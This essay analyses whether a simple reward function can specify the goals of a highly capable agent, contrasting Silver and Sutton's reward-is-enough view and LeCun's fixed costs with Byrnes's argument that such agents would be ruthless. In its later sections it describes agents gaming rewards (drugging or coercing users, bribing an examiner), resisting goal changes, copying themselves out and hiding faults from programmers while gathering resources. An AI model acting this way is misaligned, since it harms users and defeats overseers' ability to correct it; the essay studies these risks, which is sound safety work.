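# Can a simple reward function specify the goals of a highly capable agent?

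## What a reward function does, and what it would mean for it to specify a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program takes, a piece of code called the reward function returns a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that these numbers add up to a higher total over time. DeepMind used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and AI companies now use it in the later stages of training language models.

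A reward function can be very short. For a board game, it only has to return +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program learns everything else, from openings to endgames, by playing. Some researchers think that a similarly simple reward, in a rich enough world, could produce general intelligence. Others reply that it would produce great ability but leave the machine's goals wrong or unsettled. Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, since people often use "reward", "value", "utility" and "goal" interchangeably.

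### The learning loop

Researchers call the learner an agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward. For example, a robot that collects empty cans in an office observes its battery level, chooses whether to search, wait or recharge, and gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

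What the learning algorithm tries to increase is the return, meaning the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) shows that if the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting the reward sooner. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction ends at the next step, in which case an agent that acts ten times a second with a γ of 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead. The discount factor is not part of the reward function, but it helps determine which behaviour scores best, so two designers who write the same reward function but choose different discount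 factors have set different tasks.

The agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, and it is the policy that training ultimately has to improve. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return that a situation or plan will bring. In chess the difference between reward and value is stark: every move before the last earns a reward of zero, so only the value function can separate a strong position from a hopeless one. A common rule for learning it is

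V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received in between, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values its position at 0.5, makes a move, receives no reward, and lands in a position it values at 0.8. With γ at 0.99, the revised value would be 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, which is 0.292 above the old estimate. With η at 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to about 0.53. Over many games, such corrections spread the result of the last move back through the estimates for earlier positions, all the way to the first.

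Later arguments depend on the difference between model-free and model-based agents. A model-free agent learns only which actions to repeat. If a high return follows an action, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, so it can try out plans in its model of the world before it acts, but it needs a way to score them. In a model-based actor-critic agent, the policy (the actor) proposes actions and the learned value function (the critic) scores the imagined plans. Model-free agents can have critics too, but mainly to make training more stable.

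Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on aligning agents that plan, explains this consequence in *Reward Function Design*. Such an agent uses its value function to judge plans, and the reward function is applied only after the agent has acted. Training brings the value function closer to the reward function, but the two can still differ on plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The next correction usually fixes the error, but it comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite the reward function.

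### A change of sign

Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates how changing a few characters of code in a reward function can change what an agent learns to do. Suppose a learner like AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trains on Reversi, where the player with more discs at the end wins. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes superhuman at Reversi. With the signs swapped, the same network and training make it superhuman at losing.

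Something similar happened by accident when Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, using a reward fitted to people's ratings (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). A rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a second term, which governs how far the model drifts from ordinary text, and the model stayed fluent. Because the raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and found the "maximally bad output" only after it had finished.

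Both cases show that the reward function strongly affects behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about goals in a wider world. In Reversi, the designer only wants the program to win, the rules never change, and the program can play as many practice games as computing time allows. Few things that people want from a machine are like that. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. That division is reasonable for board games, because the reward is easier to write than to maximise.

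### Reward, value, utility and goal

The designer writes the reward function, and the agent learns its value function from experience. Utility, a concept from decision theory, is distinct from both and ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. According to *Utility versus Reward function*, a reward function takes in the agent's history of actions and observations and the agent receives its output, whereas a utility function takes in states of the world and no one receives its output.

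Imagine a cleaning robot whose reward rises as its camera picks up less dirt. The robot can raise its reward by covering the lens. A robot that preferred clean floors as such would gain nothing by doing so. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik calls the distinction between an agent's reward signal and its utility function crucial for clear thinking about alignment, and complains that people rarely draw it.

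"Goal" is the most ambiguous of the four terms. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent's policy leads it to pursue from the measure of success that its reward function supplies. For someone eating ice cream, the ice cream is the target and the brain's reward signal is the measure. From here on, "goal" always means the target, which is what the trained agent in fact steers towards. The textbook statement that reward defines the goal of a learning problem can be true of the problem without settling what the trained agent will pursue.

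*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for whether an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal, which needs no access to the agent's internals. Behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well without further tuning. This implies nothing about the agent's inner desires, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. That matters because training only tests the agent in the settings that training contains.

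### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, means scoring high on the reward function in a way its designer did not want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for points drove in circles while on fire, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The reward function was at fault because it gave this behavior a high score.

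In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that proves wrong in new situations. This can happen even when the reward function was correct throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early demonstration, describes an agent that learned to run to the end of a level, although it was rewarded for reaching a coin.

In Shah and colleagues' main example, an agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses it for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent could observe its reward falling, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and start exploring.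 It still followed the bot, navigating skilfully as it continued to lose reward.

In training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the bot" had earned the same reward. The reward function was correct, but nothing in the training distinguished the two. The researchers also tried turning the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. They count that as a failure of capability, since the agent no longer did anything coherent. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent competently does a different task and could still do the intended one, perhaps after a little tuning. The competent failure also earned less reward here than incompetence would have. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, well above the score of the agent that followed the bot.

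We can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward function. The burning boat scores high, so its designer needs a better reward function. The agent following the misleading bot scores below zero, so rewriting the reward function would not obviously have helped. Byrnes and others call the boat's kind of failure outer misalignment, a mismatch between the designer's intention and the reward function. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the reward function and what the agent has learned to value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can also occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

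More varied training sometimes prevents misgeneralization. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples in a grid where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. When they were then run for 200 steps, they kept gathering shields, at the expense of apples, after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. All the agents had the same reward function. It is less clear whether more varied training would work for a highly capable agent, because its designers would have to create the relevant situations in advance, including ones in which it could escape their control.

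Greater ability doesn't automatically help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner whose learned estimate of reward has a systematic bias. With a better model of the world, that planner may pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether a simple reward function can specify the goals of a highly capable agent runs together three questions that can have different answers:

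1. Ability: is a simple reward enough to produce a highly capable agent?

2. Expression: can a simple reward function express the goal its designer wants, so that the behaviour with the highest return is the behaviour the designer had in mind?

3. Adoption: will the trained agent take up that goal, and keep it?

If a designer wants honest profit but trains an agent on profit alone, the agent might become very capable even though the reward function fails to express the designer's goal. With the sphere-visiting agent, the reward function expressed the intended goal, but the agent did not adopt it. For a reward function to fully specify a capable agent's goal, it must express that goal and the agent must adopt it. Evidence about the agent's ability alone cannot establish either.

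A "simple" reward function here is one that fits in a few lines of code or reads off one measured quantity, such as win or loss, profit or an exam score. A large neural network trained to imitate human judgements is not simple in this sense. Some cases fall in between. One line of code can read a "reward" button, but the person pressing it is not simple, and an exam score is one number that depends on a whole syllabus. Because short code can rely on something complex, it helps to check what the code is connected to.

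A goal is "stable" if it survives further training, new situations, and the agent's own power to change itself. Stability is not always desirable. In Byrnes's example in *The technical alignment problem*, an agent that wants to cure cancer sees that its programmer is about to give it a different task, predicts that this will make a cure less likely, and looks for a way to prevent the change. An agent with a mistaken goal would have the same reason to protect it. Explaining the mistake to the agent would not help, because an agent can understand what its designers intended without adopting it as a goal.

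The most confident position on ability is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment can produce general intelligence. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, repeat a version of it in a chapter that Byrnes quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). They grant, however, that a single fixed signal does not seem able to steer an AI towards whatever its users want. They propose letting a neural network choose and combine measured signals to suit the user's request, and correcting the network with the user's feedback, so that the reward comes from a learned model instead of a short written rule.

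Byrnes largely accepts the claim about ability but rejects the plan for goals. *My AGI Threat Model* predicts that simple reward functions will help researchers publish, get funding and improve learning algorithms, but will "certainly lead to misaligned AIs". Others, in the discussion around *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, doubt that reward specifies a goal for the agent at all. They see reward and value functions as "sources of reinforcement that shape the circuits inside the agent", and goals as parts of the agent's own plans. Separately, Abel and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no standard reward function can express the task, however long its code. A standard reward function depends only on the current state and action, not on the history.

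## The case that a simple reward in a rich world is enough

Silver, Singh and two colleagues, all then at DeepMind, proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (2021). It holds that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an animal or a machine sees, remembers, plans and talks because doing so brings it more reward. AI researchers have more often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for vision or parsing sentences for language, and have then struggled to combine the abilities.

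Silver and colleagues claim that in a complicated enough world, almost any reward would produce much the same abilities, even a reward that has nothing to do with intelligence. The claim would be trivial if the designer chose the reward to suit the ability, since anyone can train a machine to identify objects by rewarding it for each object it gets right. They treat the older claim that rewards can represent every goal as a separate one, and mention it in a footnote.

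### One goal, many skills

A squirrel whose only reward is a full stomach has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and bluff about the locations so that other squirrels don't steal them. Even picking up a nut is hard, since nuts vary in shape, branches move in the wind, and the squirrel ages and gets injured. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty forks under glare or half buried in a pile. It would also need some language, to predict mess from what people say, and enough social skill "to encourage young children to make less mess".

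The most extreme example is a reward of +1 for each round pebble the agent collects. The agent could begin by picking up pebbles on a beach. It would collect more if it understood the tides, used vehicles, quarried and shaped its own pebbles, persuaded people to help, or founded a corporation. The reward function is one line of code once some device can recognise a round pebble, and it includes none of these skills. They help the agent get more pebbles because the world contains tides, quarries and people.

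Silver and colleagues take their historical evidence from Go. Researchers had long worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately, and struggled to combine them in one program. AlphaZero, learning only from wins and losses, discovered new openings and learned how to balance territory against influence and to play safe when ahead, as parts of one way of playing. The same method produced different skills in chess because chess has different rules.

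They then go through seven abilities, some of which look hard to get from a reward.

A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so some of its knowledge must be innate. But an early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No brain has room for all the knowledge these possible lives would require, so an agent that does well has to learn as it goes.

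Researchers usually train perception programs to make as few errors as possible on labelled examples. For an animal, the harm an error does depends on what the animal is doing. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous when swimming than when walking. Turning to check for predators also takes time and energy. An agent that maximises reward has reason to weigh the harm of errors against the effort of looking, and to act in order to perceive, for example by hitting a nut with a rock to see if it breaks.

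Game theorists often describe social intelligence as an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of the environment. An agent that can predict and influence them will usually get more reward, and it can do better than an equilibrium strategy would by exploiting their mistakes. Among rivals who are also learning, it may need to bluff and hide information.

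They explain language similarly. They grant that predicting text had already solved many problems in grammar and meaning, but point out that people use language to achieve things. A salesperson learns which words make sales, and a politician which words win votes. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm. Some situations, such as a new disease, also require language that no existing text contains.

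On this view, imitation is much broader than copying a teacher's recorded actions. A baby can learn by watching its mother without access to her muscle commands, and somebody who sees a log lying across a stream can get the idea of a bridge. An animal generalises when it finds a new fruit tree or looks for food after an injury, without anyone marking where one task ends and the next begins. General intelligence then needs no separate training scheme with hundreds of tasks, because a long enough life in a varied world already contains them, even if the only reward is for keeping a battery charged.

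### What is argued and what is conjectured

Part of the argument is almost purely logical. If no agent can get a high reward in some world without a certain skill, then any agent that gets one there has that skill. The further claim, that getting a high reward in our world requires such skills for almost any reward, rests on examples. These are persuasive for perception, movement and memory, since it is hard to think of any goal on Earth that an agent could pursue well without noticing its surroundings.

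The examples are weaker for higher abilities such as language and engineering. Squirrels live in the same world as people and would benefit from more nuts, but they have never built machines to harvest them. A squirrel can survive on a tiny fraction of the nuts it could have, and it needs neither language nor engineering to get them. The hypothesis therefore relies heavily on the agent maximising its reward, because how much intelligence a reward produces depends on how close the agent comes to the maximum. That depends in turn on the agent's brain and how it learns.

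Silver and colleagues present it as a conjecture that a real agent could learn to come that close. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience it would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their evidence is successes in board games, Atari video games and robotic grasping, all of which they describe as far narrower than the world animals face.

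The record since then is mixed. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that agents like AlphaZero never progressed from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Most of the field moved to language models, which learned a far wider range of skills by imitating human text. So an agent can become broadly capable without learning most of its abilities from reward. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which says only that reward would be sufficient, but it removes one reason to believe it, that nothing else seemed likely to work.

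There is better evidence that reward can take a machine beyond what people know. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, who have invested in Silver's new company, reports that DeepMind's Go program rose from a rating of about 3,700 to over 5,000 when DeepMind dropped human games from its training. In both cases, though, a computer could check the result exactly, whereas profit, health and user satisfaction are much easier to measure wrongly.

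If rewards based on hunger, cleanliness or pebbles would all produce similar abilities, as the hypothesis implies, then we can infer very little from an agent's abilities about which reward its designer chose. Silver and colleagues nearly make this point when they suggest that intelligence may often arise in a way that is "orthogonal" to the goal. In that case, a designer who only wants intelligence can use almost any reward.

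### Where the difficulty would lie

If the hypothesis is right, most research effort should go into learning algorithms. The pebble reward takes only one line to write, and the hard part is training an agent with that reward until it can build a pebble corporation.

One obstacle is exploration. An agent that acts at random will sometimes pick up a pebble, but in practice it will never register a company, so there is no success for trial and error to reinforce. Another obstacle is credit assignment. If the first lorry of pebbles arrives three years after the agent begins its plan, the algorithm has to work out which of many millions of actions led to the delivery.

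Discounting makes this harder. Suppose an agent acts once a second with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A pebble that arrives in an hour is 3,600 steps away, so its value is multiplied by 0.99³⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the agent has practically no reason to wait for it. For a pebble a year away to count half as much as a pebble now, γ would have to be within about 0.00000002 of 1. The designer can set γ that high, but the algorithm then has to estimate returns over tens of millions of steps.

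Silver and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself, in reply to the objection that a single number carries too little information. A value function turns one distant reward into many earlier signals, such as feedback on the opening moves of a chess game. A model of the world improves with every observation, including those without reward, and the agent can use it to plan. The agent can also learn by watching others. Silver and colleagues leave open which combination of methods would work, and call this the central question of their field.

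This helps explain why textbooks give reward design only a few paragraphs, which Byrnes complains about. Someone who believed the hypothesis would deliberately give it that little space. Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook, has kept the same priorities. In a keynote at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, he named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck to superintelligent agents.

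### Rewards from the world

By 2025, Silver and Sutton also had to explain how anyone would direct such an agent. They start by criticising how companies train language models. An expert typically judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they think it limits what the model can learn, because training doesn't reward a strategy for being better than the expert realises.

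Silver and Sutton want rewards based on the consequences of an agent's actions rather than on human prejudgment, and they call these grounded rewards. Human reports can still count as grounded. A person who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good supplies a grounded reward, whereas an expert who rates the recipe on paper is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other candidates, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, error rates, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material in a simulator.

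Many of these signals would make a simple reward function, but an agent that maximised just one would pursue only that goal, such as raising profit or lowering carbon dioxide. Silver and Sutton therefore want a neural network to choose and combine the signals for each user, based on the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, the reward could simply be an exam result.

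Fitness is their more complicated example. A user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the network returns some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. They don't specify the function, but the simplest choice would be a weighted sum:

r = w₁h + w₂s + w₃d

Here h is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, s is the extra sleep in hours per night, and d is the extra steps per day in thousands. The network sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Suppose it first sets them all to 1, and the agent considers two plans. Running at dawn would lower the heart rate by 3, reduce sleep by an hour and add 5,000 steps, for a reward of 3 − 1 + 5 = 7. Evening walks and an earlier bedtime would lower the heart rate by 2 and add half an hour of sleep and 2,000 steps, for a reward of 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5. The agent recommends running at dawn because it has the higher reward.

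After two weeks, the user reports feeling exhausted. The network then raises the weight on sleep to 4 and cuts the weight on steps to 0.5. Running at dawn now scores 3 − 4 + 2.5 = 1.5, while walks and earlier nights score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the agent changes its advice. The user's complaint was enough to change the formula, and the user didn't need to know what was wrong with it.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation because one search runs inside another. At the lower level, the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the highest return under the current weights. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead to the behaviour the user is most satisfied with. Because the lower level can learn from sensor readings all day and the upper level needs only an occasional comment from the user, Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large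 amount of learning without human help.

In a footnote, they offer another way to see the design, in which the user's feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the weighted sum is an internal reward that the system builds to earn more of it. On this reading, the simple reward is the top-level rule "maximise the user's reported satisfaction", and the system learns everything below it. Whether the agent ends up with the right goal then depends heavily on whether reported satisfaction is safe to maximise. Byrnes argues that it isn't, because an agent could also raise it by putting pressure on the user.

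### The answer to the paperclip story

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone asks a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. The story is an objection to building powerful agents with simple rewards. Silver and Sutton reply that a bad reward can be changed. They argue that as paperclip production began to do harm, people would show concern, and the system would modify the reward function before the machine used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set targets for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them.

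Silver gave a fuller version on DeepMind's podcast, which Byrnes quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver imagines a system that has the overall goal of supporting human well-being and understands people's signals of distress and happiness. If it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would choose a different combination of signals to optimise. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said an enormous amount of research remained.

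The answer works well for harms that are gradual, visible and reversible, like the tired user's. It depends on people noticing the harm in time and the machine not interfering with their feedback. Silver's version also assumes that the system already has human well-being as its overall goal, but how to reliably give it that goal is the question in dispute.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge some other risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they expect an agent that keeps learning to cope better with broken hardware or a pandemic than a fixed system would, and to notice when its behaviour upsets people. They also expect the slow pace of the physical world to limit how fast AI can improve itself, since even a drug that an AI designs has to go through real trials. They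 write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### LeCun's hard-wired costs

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, proposes a different design but is similarly confident that the designer can set the agent's goals. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a model-based agent that picks the actions with the lowest expected cost, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. One part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, measures the agent's immediate discomfort, much as pain and hunger do in animals. The designer hard-wires this part, and learning can't alter it. A second part, the trainable critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it acts as a value function.

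LeCun would build the agent's basic drives into the intrinsic cost. Low cost in new situations would make the agent curious, and low cost when it perceives joy in nearby people would give it something like empathy. In later talks, LeCun added guardrail objectives, further costs that the planner must respect whatever its task. A household robot might have one against moving a knife quickly near a person, and would have to cook dinner without doing so.

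To keep the agent safe, Silver and Sutton want a reward that people can keep correcting, while LeCun wants a cost that nothing can change, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. A fixed cost preserves bad drives as well as good ones, so the designer has to get it right at the start. It is also less simple than it sounds, because the agent needs a trained network to recognise something like "joy in nearby people", and that network can be wrong about faces unlike those in its training data. The critic is learned too, so it can misjudge unfamiliar plans even when the hard-wired part of the cost is correct.

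Byrnes treats both proposals as examples of eminent researchers believing they already know, at least in outline, how to make such agents care about people. That is a little harsh on Silver and Sutton, given their caveats, but it is fair in one respect, because neither proposal specifies a reward or cost function in enough detail for others to look for loopholes.

### Silver and Sutton in 2026

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead London-based Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed round ever (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). The company still had no product in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

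The company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover everything from its own experience. Huang and Lin write that it will use no pretraining and no human data. That is stricter than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. The lack of human data matters for goals as well as ability, because a language model picks up much ordinary human behaviour from the text it learns to predict. An agent trained without human data would have to get any concern for people from its reward and its environment, so the choice of reward would matter more than it does for a language model. Huang and Lin describe how the superlearner will learn, but not what its reward will be.

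Silver's public statements on safety are mostly about intentions. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, another investor reports pressing Silver on governance before investing, and quotes the reply that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity".

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need updating. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say their goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton still thinks the main obstacle is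 learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes him at the launch calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

In the interview, Sutton also calls having a goal a central part of the mind. But an agent that never stops learning never has a final value function, so what it steers towards can keep changing after release. This leaves room for the kind of correction Silver and Sutton hope for. It also means that the agent a designer tests before release will later be different.

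Sutton worries less than Silver about whether an AI's goals match ours. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said of threatening AIs that "they don't even exist yet", and asked whether the threat is a property of the machines or something that people project onto them. In a 2025 keynote, covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton argued for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. If that works, a designer doesn't need to find exactly the right reward, as long as an agent with some other goal would still have reason to cooperate with people once it no longer needed them.

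## The case that a simple reward gives ability but the wrong goals

Steven Byrnes accepts much of what Silver and Sutton say. He expects reinforcement learning agents, rather than language models, to be the first machines that far surpass people. He thinks they will need long-term goals to do so, and that a fairly simple reward function could produce such an agent. But he disagrees with them about what the agent would want. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he predicts that it would be "a bit like a human sociopath". It would cooperate with its programmers and users while that served its purposes, and turn on them when it didn't.

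Such an agent would be indifferent to people, though not necessarily malicious, just as a chess program is indifferent to everything except the game. Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips, but he worries about agents that act in the wider world, where people can obstruct a goal or be useful for it.

### Search or imitation

Byrnes gives his positive argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Very few sequences of actions lead to a successful company, so an AI acting at random would almost never found one and run it for years without help. If an AI does this, something about how it chooses its actions must explain its success, and Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

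An AI can choose its actions by search or by imitation. In search, it has preferences about how the future turns out and looks for actions that will satisfy them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work this way. In imitation, it learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. An imitator is roughly as ruthless as the people it copies, and most people are not very ruthless.

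A search algorithm finds whatever scores best, by any means available. Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", a powerful planner searches for ways to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, and one plan that scores well is to drug the human by force. Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". As evidence, he points to the experience of people who built these agents in the 2010s and found them ruthless whenever they worked at all.

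Byrnes argues that an agent without social drives would not pick up ordinary decency by watching people. If it saw a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. Learning what Ahmed feels wouldn't change what the agent wants, just as predicting an animal's behaviour doesn't stop a hunter from killing it. Most people do start to want things because someone they admire wants them, but Byrnes attributes that to innate drives, which a programmer would have to build into a machine.

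The argument establishes less than its title suggests. People also search for plans, and most people aren't sociopaths. When a commenter raised this, Byrnes replied that people have social instincts because evolution specifically selected for them. So search makes an agent thorough, but whether it is also callous depends on its objective. To predict callousness, the argument must also show that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would do for a machine what those instincts do for us.

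Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation, but this doesn't reassure him. He thinks that if they keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and another kind of AI will overtake them. He thinks engineers could take them further only by making them rely on search.

To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they could invent new sciences, each building on the last, as people have done since 30,000 BC. They would have to keep retraining on their own ideas, and they would need some way to choose which ideas to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, "what works" would be an objective, and after enough centuries that objective would outweigh whatever they had learned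 from human text.

A more optimistic commenter suggests that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that the models could judge new lessons by their existing values, as people do. The commenter grants that long training on outcomes might break a good character, but thinks it more than 50% likely that it wouldn't. Byrnes doubts that good character would survive unlimited learning of this kind, and asks where the data for all the retraining would come from. Continued character training would supply a steady share of that data, which is at least part of an answer. Neither cites an experiment that shows whether character training would outweigh training on outcomes.

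Another commenter asked why there should be only two explanations. For instance, one could let a model think for a very long time and train it on the results, or build a large conventional program that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes expects mistakes to compound in the first case. In the second, he says, the models would have to understand whole new fields from notes alone, which he compares to teaching linear algebra to a model that had seen none of it in training. He also says that if a third approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reason to take his list seriously, but not proof that it is complete.

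Byrnes says he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning, without any human text, and the model wasn't ruthless. That result would count against his view, and Silver's company may end up running something close to this test.

### Gaming the measured signals

Byrnes applies the argument to Silver and Sutton's plan by asking how an agent could raise each of their proposed signals without doing what the user wanted. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's hours of sleep could drug the user.

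A user who wants to learn Spanish over five years might set an agent's reward to the user's exam result. The agent could copy itself, earn or steal as much money as possible, and spend it on tutors or on research into brain implants. It could also bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't help, because an agent with enough power can force people to give good feedback, or alter them so that they show fewer signs of distress. Byrnes invites readers to write down any reward function for human well-being, and offers to explain how an agent could game it.

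Silver and Sutton would answer that their network adjusts the weights when the user complains. Byrnes pictures this network as a small learning system inside the reward function. It gets its own reward from two buttons marked "good" and "bad", and it sets the weights on perhaps a hundred measured signals. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every setting of the weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

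The fitness example shows how this could happen. The better of the agent's two plans scored 7 with the first weights and 5 with the revised ones. Suppose a third plan is to lock the user in a gym by day and sedate them at night. This lowers their resting heart rate by 15, adds two hours of sleep and adds 30,000 steps. It scores 15 + 2 + 30 = 47 with the first weights and 15 + 8 + 15 = 38 with the revised ones. Because it beats the other plans on all three signals, no set of positive weights can rank it below them. A negative weight on steps might, but then the agent would have a reason to stop the user walking.

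This doesn't prove that every combination of signals is bad. Byrnes admits that he may have misread a vague description, and a network that received all of the agent's interactions with the user as input could do more than set a hundred weights. The quality of the reward would then depend on how accurately the network scores situations, and the agent could look for ones that it scores wrongly.

Shortening the agent's time horizon might help. An agent rewarded for improving the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over a gym or a country. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a version of this called MONA, which limits how far ahead the agent optimises for its reward. Byrnes thinks it gives up too much ability, because the long plans that make such agents dangerous also make them useful. He notes that Silver and Sutton look forward to agents with effective strategies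 that people don't understand, while the MONA researchers describe such strategies as a danger to avoid.

### Why correcting faults might stop working

Researchers have been training agents with flawed reward functions for decades, and many of those agents work well. Byrnes credits "the usual agent debugging loop", in which programmers train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like what they see, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. In CoastRunners, they could reward the burning boat for passing points along the course, or remove the targets it kept hitting.

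Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to make companies a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan around its programmers as it would around any other obstacle. An agent that expects its programmers to change it if they notice a problem will make sure they don't notice. It will behave well in front of them while it gathers resources or copies itself elsewhere.

Before that point, a less capable agent might try to hide something and fail. Byrnes fears that programmers would respond with the same loop, training the agent until they no longer saw warning signs, and then believe they had solved the problem.

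If he is right, Silver's answer to the paperclip story fails for the most capable agents, because it relies on people showing distress and the system responding. A commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might argue that researchers will have time to improve their methods before any AI can do irreversible harm. This depends largely on how long an agent that can deceive its programmers takes to become able to overpower them. If that takes years, researchers could study deceptive agents while they are still fairly harmless. Byrnes expects progress at that stage to be very fast, but says in the same thread that he is not justifying this claim.

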